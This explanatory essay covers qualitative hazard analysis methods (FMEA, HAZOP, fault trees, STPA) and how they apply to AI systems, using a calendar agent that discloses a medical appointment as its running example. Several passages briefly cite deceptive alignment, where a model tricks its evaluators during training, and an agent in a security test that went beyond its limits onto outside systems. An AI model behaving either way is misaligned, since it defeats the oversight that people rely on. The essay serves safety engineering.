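# Qualitative risk and hazard analysis for choosing AI safeguards

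## What a hazard analysis has to decide

Qualitative risk assessment is a way of judging, before an accident happens, how a system could cause harm, how bad the harm would be and what should prevent it. Analysts reason from the system's design and expert knowledge, and rely less on measured accident rates than an insurer would. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have used it for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow their methods.

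Hazard analysis is the part of that work in which assessors go through a system step by step, looking for ways it can cause harm and the causes behind them. Somebody then has to act on what they find by adding a safeguard, changing the design, releasing the system as it stands or abandoning it.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The terms need to be defined first, because people use each one in several ways. Staff at Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards wrote a glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, for that reason. Many safety standards take their definitions from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two international federations of national standards bodies, wrote it for people who draft standards for products of all kinds.

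ISO/IEC defines harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. This omits privacy and fair treatment, which software can damage without physically hurting anyone. For AI, harm must therefore be defined more widely, as damage to people, property or anything else of value that the assessors want to protect. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

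A bottle of caustic drain cleaner is a hazard in every house that has one, because the liquid can burn the throat of anyone who swallows it. The risk differs from house to house, and is far smaller where children never visit. ISO/IEC breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Here, these depend on whether a small child lives in the house and can reach the cupboard, whether the child opens the bottle and drinks, and whether an adult is close enough to step in.

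ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard with the number ISO 31000, has a different definition of risk: the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect may be good or bad. That suits a company weighing an investment. It suits safety less well, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that the standard deals with risk to an organisation, whereas advanced AI also endangers society at large. A developer whose objectives leave out strangers could harm them and still record a small risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey of unsolved problems with the most capable general-purpose models, take their sequence of stages from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority on matters of safety. That is a sensible division of labour. (A third edition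 of ISO's *Risk management* is in committee draft, so its wording may change.)

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC calls it a "risk reduction measure", while ISO calls it a "control" and warns that controls may not have the effect people assume. A childproof cap on a bottle of drain cleaner is a safeguard that leaves the hazard in place, whereas replacing the drain cleaner with a plunger removes it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, since caps break and adults forget to close them.

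Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. Calling a system safe is therefore a claim about what people accept as well as about engineering.

### The stages and what each one decides

Assessors first set the scope and the criteria. They decide where the system ends, who uses it, who else it affects and which uses to consider. ISO/IEC asks for both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means predictable uses that the maker did not intend, such as pouring drain cleaner into an old lemonade bottle.

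The team must also decide at this point how much risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues cite limits from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable, with the wide range in between open to argument. ISO calls for the criteria to be in place when the assessment begins, though they can be revised later. Otherwise, a team could wait for the results and set its limit just above them.

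Identification produces the list of hazards the team will study. A hazard that nobody writes down gets no estimate and, except by luck, no safeguard. ISO asks assessors to include sources of risk outside their organisation's control, and to consider their biases and the limits of their knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the team also record the scope, assumptions and methods of the search in the list, or risk register, which lets later readers see where the team didn't look.

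In the analysis stage, assessors work out how each hazard could lead to harm, how likely and how severe that harm is, and how well the existing safeguards work. They then assign each risk a level and judge how far to trust it. This stage overlaps with hazard identification. ISO/IEC treats the search for hazards as part of risk analysis, while ISO keeps it separate, and many of the methods identify and analyze hazards at the same time.

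Evaluation compares those results with the criteria. ISO lists five decisions that can follow: do nothing further, consider ways of treating the risk, study it more, keep the existing safeguards, or reconsider the objectives, which can mean giving up the project.

The last stage is to reduce the risks that are too high. The team chooses safeguards, puts them in place, checks whether they work and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, the team repeats these steps. Both standards caution that a measure against one risk may create another. For example, a high shelf keeps the drain cleaner away from a child but puts it above the face of an adult who reaches for it. ISO calls this stage "risk treatment" and includes buying insurance in it. Ziosi and colleagues leave such options out, because insurance moves the cost of an accident to someone else without protecting anyone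 from the accident.

### Qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative results

A qualitative assessment produces descriptions and categories. For the drain cleaner, an assessor might write that a toddler alone in the kitchen could open the bottle within minutes, that the burns would be severe, and that the event is unlikely if the cupboard is locked. Readers can see the reasoning and argue with it, but they cannot add two such judgements together or tell how much less likely one event is than another.

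A semi-quantitative assessment attaches numbers to the categories, such as 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for severity. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood against impact. The scores rank the risks, but a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2, so arithmetic on the scores can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

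Quantitative assessment estimates the probability and amount of harm. For example, it might estimate how many households in 100,000 will have a child poisoned in a given year, with a range around the figure. An assessor can compare that figure with a limit like the one in aviation and estimate how much a childproof cap would lower it.

All of these involve judgement. ISO uses "likelihood" for the chance of something happening, whether that chance is measured or a matter of opinion, and whether it is expressed in words or numbers. Touzet and colleagues want more numbers in AI risk assessment, but they accept that quantifying a risk always takes some judgement and that people tend to give too much weight to figures that look precise. ISO notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and it recommends combining techniques in such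 cases.

### Why AI pushes assessors toward judgement

Hospitals and poison centres count drain cleaner accidents, so an assessor can obtain the figures. Assessors of AI have far less data. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database exist, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of them depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that drew most attention over the most probable or most severe. Even a complete record would describe older systems in older uses. Many safeguards are also recent, and some have no sustained record in real use, so an assessor cannot look up how often they fail.

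A second difficulty is that nobody specified how a modern AI model works inside. An aircraft engineer chooses each part for a purpose and can say what it should do. An AI developer instead runs an optimisation procedure that fits an enormous number of internal values to data, and this produces no blueprint of the resulting logic. Touzet and colleagues conclude that such a model's behaviour is less predictable than that of conventional machinery, and that observing it in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about what it will do elsewhere. Assessors therefore have to test the model and judge how far the results apply outside the laboratory.

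The uses are also open-ended. The uses and misuses of drain cleaner can be listed on a page, but a general-purpose model may write software in one office and summarise medical records in another. What it can do also depends on the prompt, the tools and the other software around it. As Ziosi and colleagues note, developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms emerge only after other companies have built it into their products. Early assessors therefore have to imagine what those products will be.

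Finally, the system being assessed keeps changing. A new version of the model, or a new tool for the old version, can make an earlier estimate obsolete. Test results may also understate what a system can do later, because users may give it more computing time or better tools than the testers did. Touzet and colleagues therefore want assessors to keep revising their work as evidence comes in.

These difficulties don't rule out using numbers. Where no accident record exists, Touzet and colleagues would ask specialists to estimate probabilities under a formal procedure that limits bias. The result is still expert opinion, so using numbers instead of words doesn't replace judgement with data. The difficulties also affect some systems more than others. A program with one job and a few tools has a much shorter list of uses than a general assistant, even if the model inside it is just as opaque.

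### A calendar agent that reveals too much

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) chose a narrow system because, they argue, it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a very wide scope. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans the work, decides which tools to call, and uses the result of each call in its next step.

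Their example manages a calendar. After each edit the agent looks for scheduling conflicts and resolves them, which may mean delaying, cancelling or moving a meeting, and it notifies the people involved. Most conflicts have more than one reasonable solution, and an agent that can negotiate by email is more flexible than a program with fixed rules. It has three tools:

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
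- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

In the example from Doshi and colleagues, the user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to one o'clock the next day. The agent points out that it clashes with a one-hour work meeting with Bob at noon and offers to move the meeting to three o'clock. The user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses the medical appointment. No attacker is involved. The example illustrates how such a harm could come about, but it isn't evidence of how often it does.

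Analysts disagree about how to search even a system as small as this one for hazards. Some go through it part by part, asking how each component could fail and what would follow. Others treat safety as a control problem and study the commands and feedback that pass between people and software. Some ask a panel of specialists for their judgement, often over several rounds of anonymous questions. Those who favour putting numbers on risk argue that decision-makers need probabilities and amounts of harm to compare one danger with another. AI developers use capability thresholds, which tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do, and safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The same three questions apply to each approach: whether its methods find the hazards that matter, how its findings lead to the choice of particular safeguards, and how they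 settle what a system should do when something goes wrong.

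## Looking for failures part by part

The oldest of these approaches assumes that harm begins when a part fails or a function departs from what its designers intended, as when a valve sticks or a pump starts too late. A system has a limited number of parts, and engineers know from experience most of the ways each one fails. A team can therefore go through the parts systematically before anyone gets hurt, write down what each failure would lead to, and deal with the worst. Other people can then check the list for missing failures, which they couldn't do if an expert simply felt that the system was safe.

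SAE International, which writes engineering standards, claims in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) that this method "ensures that no potential failure mode is overlooked" over a product's life. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, is more modest about the method he adapted for robots, and writes that no single technique finds every hazard. The more modest claim is enough to justify using these methods, since a search that follows rules should leave fewer gaps than one that relies on memory.

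### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to United States military work in the 1940s, according to microTOOL's *Tool for Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a software vendor's guide. A team divides a system into parts, or a process into steps, and fills in one worksheet row for each way a part or step could fail. The row records the failure mode, its cause and effect, and how someone would notice it.

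The team then scores the row. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA to developing text-to-image models, describes the usual procedure. The team rates severity, likelihood of occurrence, and detection from 1 to 10. A detection score of 10 means that the existing checks are least likely to catch the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which can run from 1 to 1,000. The team proposes an action for each failure mode, starting with the highest number.

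Here are a few illustrative rows for the calendar agent, with invented scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D).

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | How someone would notice | S | O | D | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` | Saves the new time in the wrong time zone | People join an hour early | Missing setting | An attendee complains | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |
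| `send_email` | Sends a message to the wrong person | A client learns of the user's medical appointment | Two contacts share a name | The client replies | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| `list_events` | Returns only some of the events | The agent misses a conflict | Very full calendar | The user sees a double booking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |

By these numbers, the team should fix the time zone error first, even though it only makes someone wait an hour, while the misdirected email reveals the user's health information to a client, which can't be undone. Because the scores are multiplied, a failure with a trivial effect can rank high if it is frequent or hard to detect. The product also doesn't show which factor made it high. A failure with a severity of 2 that happens almost constantly (2 × 9 × 5) gets the same 90 as the misdirected email.

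*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties such scores to frequencies, which shows how far the scores can stray from real amounts. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. Failures at the top are at least 500 times as frequent as those at the bottom, but on a scale of 1 to 10 their score is only ten times as large. The scale for the chance that a failure goes unnoticed runs from below one in 10,000 to above one in five, a factor of at least 2,000.

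The score is most misleading for rare catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to trick the people who judge its answers in training and later takes harmful actions of its own. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that the score would be extreme. But on the usual scales, ratings of 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detection multiply to only 100, which is less than the score for the calendar's time-zone error. Multiplying the ratings hides the severity, which is the reason to work on deceptive alignment.

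For this reason, the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" in their joint 2019 FMEA handbook. The team looks up its three scores in a table to get a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection, so a frequent but minor failure is less likely to outrank a severe one.

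Even a better table needs good scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of attempts to automate the method, describes a deep-learning system that predicted faults in industrial equipment with about 95% accuracy from historical and operating data. For a machine with years of records, that would remove some of the guesswork from the occurrence scores. But such predictions depend on the quality and coverage of the data, according to the review, and a calendar agent that has just been given its third tool has no such records.

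### Hazard and operability studies

A part can also do its job in the wrong amount, at the wrong time or in the wrong order without anything breaking. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) suits such cases better. It came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work Lawley published in 1974.

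A team of specialists first agrees on the scope and draws the system as a set of functions with flows between them. It then combines the properties of each function with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For example, "more" with temperature means a vessel that is too hot, and "reverse" with flow means liquid running back up the pipe. The guide words help the team think of deviations that few engineers would consider unprompted, such as reverse flow in every pipe. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further action.

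Guiochet worked out what the guide words mean for messages between a person and a machine. His version fits software well, as this illustration shows by applying it to the email the calendar agent sends Bob about the moved meeting.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent moves the meeting and sends nothing | Bob waits at noon |
| Before | The email goes out before the user has agreed | Bob rearranges his day for nothing |
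| Other than | The email reaches someone else | A stranger learns the user's plans |
| Part of | The email omits the new time | Bob misses the meeting |
| As well as | The email gives the new time and the reason for the change | Bob learns of the medical appointment |

The last row is the harm in the original example from Doshi and colleagues. The FMEA worksheet above included a similar harm, but only when the email tool picked the wrong recipient. Here the tool works correctly and the message reaches the right man. The guide word prompts the team to ask what else the message might contain, though someone still has to realise that the reason for a change can be private.

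Being this thorough means considering a great many combinations. Guiochet reports on three robots that work close to people, one of them a walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. The analysts combined "no" with the condition that the robot is in front of the patient, and so identified the case where a patient tries to stand with the robot out of position and falls. Another row covered a robot whose battery is nearly flat when it starts lifting someone, and there the analysts recommended working out the worst-case power consumption beforehand. Across the three projects they considered 5,207 deviations in the robots' tasks and messages and ended with 65 hazards. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, plus review by others.

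Whether each row has a definite meaning matters more than how many rows there are. Guiochet warns that a study becomes unreliable when its boundary is vague or the guide words don't suit the system, and that nobody has a systematic way of adapting the words to a new field. Language models make this harder. "More" has one meaning for the temperature of a vessel, and an engineer can work out where the danger starts. But when a model composes an email freely, "as well as" covers anything it might add, such as a diagnosis or a joke about Bob, so that single row needs a separate search.

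### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The team starts with one unwanted event and reasons back to its causes, joining them with logical gates. Under an AND gate, every cause must be present for the event to happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. Touzet and colleagues contrast this with the event tree, which runs forward from a first event and branches wherever a safeguard holds or fails. (A bow-tie diagram joins a tree of each kind around the same event.)

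Suppose the unwanted event is that Bob learns about the medical appointment through the agent. An illustrative tree might have four causes at the bottom:

- A: `list_events` gives the model the title of the appointment.
- B: the model mentions the appointment in its email to Bob.
- C: nobody checks the email before it goes out.
- D: the model uses `update_event` to write the reason into the description of the meeting, which Bob can read.

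The event occurs if (A and B and C) or (A and D). These two groups are the tree's minimal cut sets, meaning the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to cause the event. Removing any one cause from a set prevents that set from producing the event. The tree shows, as the worksheets did not, that a check on outgoing email blocks only the first set, whereas withholding the title of the appointment blocks both.

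If the causes are independent, an analyst can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of a cut set. In AI systems, they often aren't independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the agent's developer uses a second copy of the model to check the email, B and C may well occur together, because whatever caused the first copy to miss the problem in the message is likely to affect the second. Multiplying their probabilities would then understate the risk.

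Fault trees can also turn a safety target for a whole system into a requirement for one part. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose using a HAZOP to find the hazards and then a fault tree with probabilities to derive limits for the learned components. For a classifier, the limit is on the probability of misclassifying a random input drawn from expected use. They tried their framework on simulated underwater vehicles and on a wheeled or tracked ground vehicle. The method is weakest at the top of the tree, where someone has to decide how safe the whole vehicle should be. They suggest requiring it to be at least as safe as a human operator or a system without AI, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a definitive answer.

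Fault tree logic becomes less reliable as the unwanted event gets larger. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing fake media, human overseers who miss the fakes, targeted delivery to persuadable voters, and recommendation algorithms that amplify the content. They join the last branch with OR, which taken literally means that amplification alone would destabilise an election. The sketch is only meant to show the form, but it also shows that building a fault tree requires knowing which causes are jointly sufficient. Few people would claim to know which causes are sufficient to destabilise an election, even though engineers know this about the failure of a pump.

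### Finding the parts of an AI system

All of these methods need a list of parts or functions. Some parts of an AI system are easy to list, such as its tools and databases, but the model at its centre is harder to divide. Analysts have handled this in several ways, and their choice largely determines which failures they find.

This kind of analysis is easiest when the model has one narrow function. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applied FMEA to the misreading of road signs by autonomous vehicles, where mistaking a 60 km/h limit for 120 km/h could cause dangerous speeding. A system that distinguishes 40 signs can mistake one for another in 1,560 ways, and a patient team could list them all and rank them by consequence. The medical study described above, by contrast, reduced the causes of a faulty prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable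 model and an improper input. Engineers understand hardware best, and the study notes that it now rarely fails. Most of what a doctor would worry about falls under "unstable model", which doesn't separate the different ways the model could fail.

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model that writes code from a written request. They looked at the model's uses and surroundings more than its internal workings. Their approach resembles a preliminary hazard analysis, an early, broad search that relies on checklists and expert judgement. Since nobody knew the failure modes of such a model, they began by testing what it could do. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed to write correct code for tasks that run at the same time.

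They then searched for hazards under headings such as applications, alignment with the user's intentions, system design, law, security and economic effects. They considered the usual severity categories of death, injury and damage too narrow, so they added harms such as discrimination, incitement and errors that affect people's lives. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and the two ratings together determined who could accept the risk.

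The main findings included code that encodes bias, insecure code, and programmers who trust the model so much that they stop checking its work. In one sample entry, a programmer's code already contains a bug, and Codex tends to add more, which can leave the finished program open to attack. The team rated this 2B, which under its criteria means stopping operations and fixing the problem at once. Safeguards such as security-scanning tools and targeted training lowered the rating to 2C, which senior management may accept.

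A less convincing sample entry concerns hostile groups that use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, which was rated 1E (catastrophic but improbable). Limits on the rate of use and on the generation of nested or helper functions supposedly changed the rating to 3E. Such limits might make the project slower or less likely to succeed, but it is hard to see how they would make the finished weapon less deadly. Both ratings also fall in the same band, "acceptable with management review", so the safeguards made no difference to the decision. The likelihood was rated E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. Khlaaf and colleagues foresaw that this would change and called for continuous testing. Coding models have since gone far beyond that limit, so an assessor today could not justify an E for the same reason.

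Qi and colleagues applied HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that finds its dock using a camera and an image-recognition model. They divided the analysis into three levels: the whole vehicle, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. They redefined several guide words, so that "less" could mean too little data instead of too little water, and added new ones such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for deliberate attacks.

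At the level of the vehicle, the results look like good conventional engineering. If the camera sends no data, the vehicle may drift off course into an unsafe area. The proposed safeguards include a second guidance system that uses sound, a monitor that checks for blank images, and a rule to keep as far away as possible when uncertain. The development level added causes that inspecting the finished vehicle would miss, such as people mislabelling the training images or attackers contaminating the data. The innermost level was much less useful. A typical entry there lists too few layers as the cause of "wrong outputs" and more layers as the remedy. This may help someone build a better model, but it doesn't identify which wrong output would sink the vehicle.

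Qi and colleagues also tried to connect the levels, so that an analyst could trace a labelling mistake through to a collision. Their qualitative method depends on the same guide word appearing at both levels, and they admit that experts may choose different words for the same thing. Their alternative is a network of probabilities, but the numbers they publish for it are only illustrative. Without links between the levels, the team has three lists that don't explain how an accident happens.

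*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats the eleven steps of a typical machine-learning project as the parts to analyse, and does not look inside the model. Schmitt, who works on self-driving vehicles at Torc, says in Torc's *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025) that models are black boxes and that this challenges traditional safety analysis. The group therefore adapted the version of FMEA that factories use for their production processes. A ready-made worksheet links the steps to known failures, their causes and established remedies. *The ML FMEA in Action*, a follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, matches these worksheets to the requirements of several safety standards.

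This is practical, and a development team could start using it next week. The worksheet examines the development process, so it can catch mislabelled data or a forgotten test, but a team that performs all eleven steps correctly may still produce a model that tells Bob about the clinic. Agreement with standards makes certification easier, but it doesn't by itself show that the method finds more hazards.

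Pan and colleagues have the widest list. Their "AI-FMEA" sorts failures into four levels. The technical components can fail, as when a model makes a wrong prediction. The agent's working loop can fail, for example by trusting stale memory or retrying endlessly. The agent's conduct can breach its permissions or someone's privacy. A network of agents, or the people who govern it, can also fail. One incident may appear at every level. In their example, an agent in a security test found a way onto an outside network, continued past the test's limits, affected real systems without permission, and exposed weak oversight by the people in charge.

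Their summary table lists twelve failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and safeguards. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excessive permissions and the safeguards include an independent check before the agent acts. The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. That seems prudent, since Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely include how much the systems were used, and accident counts can't be turned into rates without that information. The table is a good checklist for someone starting a worksheet, but it is a synthesis of other research and has not yet been tested for failure modes it misses.

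In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Reins AI, tried FMEA's ratings on a running agent system that checks audit documents. They monitored the system and used fixed rules to decide which findings deserved human attention. They planned to combine severity, probability and exposure (how far a failure spreads), with exposure replacing FMEA's detection rating. In the experiment they could use only severity, because a single artificial test gave them no basis for rating the other two.

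In 220 runs the monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the rules sent 243 to a person. Of those 243, 220 arose because the simulator had counted hidden system files as missing documents. More worryingly, when the researchers planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents, the monitors' output looked the same as it did without the errors. The system had correctly identified each document's type at the start but failed to pass that information on, so it treated every document as an invoice, and the resulting noise hid everything else. A worksheet with one row per component could easily miss this fault, because it lay in the connection between two components.

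These methods remain rare in AI. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) attribute this to the need for experienced safety engineers and the hours of labour, and propose that language models do some of the work under human supervision. The hours are not always prohibitive. For *Beyond the ML Model*, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on an FMEA of one part or aspect of the system. But each additional part or aspect takes as long again, and a developer who changes the model every few weeks also has to revisit the earlier analyses.

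### Harm without a failed part

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that HAZOP assumes problems can arise only from deviations from the design intent. FMEA similarly assumes that problems arise from failures. Critics object that AI systems can do harm even when every part works as specified.

Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and carries out the wrong repair, although no component appears to have failed on its own. Similarly, in the Codex entry, the model continues code in the style of what came before, as it was trained to do, so it follows buggy code with more bugs. In the calendar example, `list_events` returns all details, as specified in its description, the model gives Bob a true and polite explanation, and `send_email` delivers it.

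Defenders can reply that this defines "failure" too narrowly. Besides wrong results, Pan and colleagues would count unacceptable behaviour such as privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. They treat a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning was unsound, and count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the matter to a person. By that standard, the calendar agent failed as soon as it wrote the email. Touzet and colleagues also define failure broadly, listing deceptive alignment as a failure mode of the training method.

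The reply is fair, since FMEA allows a row that reads "model reveals private information", and once the row exists the team can assign it a severity, a safeguard and an owner. But under the wider definition, somebody must first decide what the system should and shouldn't do. A mechanic already knows what a brake should do when he lists the ways it can fail. For the calendar agent, the design didn't specify what an email to a colleague may contain. A team that has thought of that rule has already found the hazard, and the worksheet only records it. Many such rows will also belong to the same part, the model, so going through the system part by part no longer divides the problem into pieces small enough to search.

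The objection applies most strongly to FMEA, because its worksheet starts from broken parts and has no natural place for working ones. HAZOP does better, since its guide word "as well as" can expose an unwanted addition to a message that arrives exactly as intended. A fault tree can include ordinary conditions alongside failures, which is why the tool's normal output appears in both cut sets, but analysts must name the harm before they can build the tree. The rival account, which treats safety as a control problem, also starts with the harm, but its search doesn't depend on finding a broken part.

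## Treating safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed this account in the early 2000s and set it out at length in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She starts from the difference between how software and hardware cause accidents: a program doesn't corrode like a valve or wear out like a pump. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most losses involving software come from mistakes in the requirements, the statement of what the software must do. Designers misjudge how the equipment behaves or overlook a situation that later arises, and the program then does exactly what they specified.

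Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for analysts gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to switch the engines off as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody mentioned it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the program wasn't supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The developers had started it early to spread out the processor's work. The program treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

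The leg sensor's signal was normal behaviour, and the early start was a sensible decision about the processor, but the combination was dangerous. A defender of FMEA could reply that "leg sensor gives a false signal" is an obvious row for a worksheet, but that row would treat normal behaviour as a fault and leave out the early start.

Leveson and Thomas also describe a day when rental cars stopped the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. The rental cars could not drive off at the port, so the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. The device worked as designed, and an engineer who tested it in a car park would have found nothing wrong.

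Safety is an emergent property, meaning one that depends on how a system's parts interact. An engineer can find a machine's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, because each part weighs the same on the bench as it does in the machine. Safety can't be calculated this way, because parts that are safe individually can still form a dangerous system.

People are among those parts. Leveson points out that operators now spend much of their time supervising automatic equipment, and that they often make mistakes because they are confused about what it is doing. The people also include managers who cut training or ignore warnings, and regulators who check only the paperwork. She distinguishes between the events of an accident, the conditions that produced them, and the organisational weaknesses that let those conditions arise. Correcting an organisational weakness can prevent many different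 accidents, whereas replacing a faulty part may prevent only one.

Leveson calls her model of accidents STAMP, short for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, safety depends on enforcing constraints on a system's behavior, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when interactions between the system's parts violate a constraint. A broken part can cause such a violation, so the model includes the older explanation that accidents come from broken parts. *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, quotes her description of safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem".

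Leveson expects AI to make the problems of automated plants worse. Her account of software needs some adjustment for language models, because the calendar agent explained the schedule change to Bob without being told to. The gap she describes remains, though, since nobody specified what the email may contain.

### The control loop

The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands, which Leveson calls control actions, to a controlled process. The controller receives feedback about what the process is doing and uses it to update its process model, which is its internal picture of the current state of things. For a human controller, the process model is what the person thinks is going on. The controller then uses a decision procedure, or control algorithm, to select the next command.

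On the Mars lander, the controller was the landing software and the process was the descent. The key control action was the command to shut down the engines, and the feedback came from the legs. The software's process model recorded that the spacecraft had landed when it was still in the air, and shutting down the engines was the correct decision given that model. In many of the accidents Leveson describes, the controller likewise acts reasonably on a false process model because the feedback was wrong, late or missing.

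Leveson and Thomas report that brake pedals kept breaking in a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't show this, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the software so that pilots could tell when they had stopped. An investigator who looked only at the broken pedals might have ordered stronger ones or blamed the pilots.

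Large systems contain many loops, which analysts draw as a hierarchy with the most authority at the top. Air traffic controllers instruct a flight crew, the crew sets the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the brakes. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow from air traffic control to the crew means only that an instruction can be sent, not that the crew will obey it. Part of the analysis is to ask what happens if the instruction never arrives or the crew ignores it. They also count training, company priorities and government regulation as forms of control.

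### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas built on this model. The team begins by identifying the losses that people with an interest in the system consider unacceptable. These can include injury, damage, a failed mission, a ruined reputation or a leak of sensitive information.

The team then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. ISO/IEC would count drain cleaner itself as a hazard, whereas here the hazard would be an open bottle within a child's reach. A hazard must also be something the designers can influence. The designers of a nuclear plant can try to prevent a release of radioactive material, but they can't control the wind direction. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about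 seven to ten hazards and leaving out component names, because a team that writes "brake failure" at this stage may overlook other reasons why an aircraft doesn't stop. The team can then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

In the second step, the team draws the control structure. For each controller, the team lists its responsibilities, works out what information the controller needs for them, and checks that feedback supplies that information. An automatic brake controller must brake after landing, so it needs to detect that the aircraft has landed, for instance through switches that respond to weight on the wheels. From the drawing alone, the team may find a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can give the same equipment conflicting commands.

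In the third step, the team goes through the commands one at a time and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four possibilities:

- The controller doesn't give a command when it is needed.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

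Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Braking is dangerous during takeoff but necessary after landing, so the analysis has to state when the controller brakes. If a command includes an amount or a direction, the team must also consider whether it is too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are "provably complete", but analysts can still miss contexts within each type.

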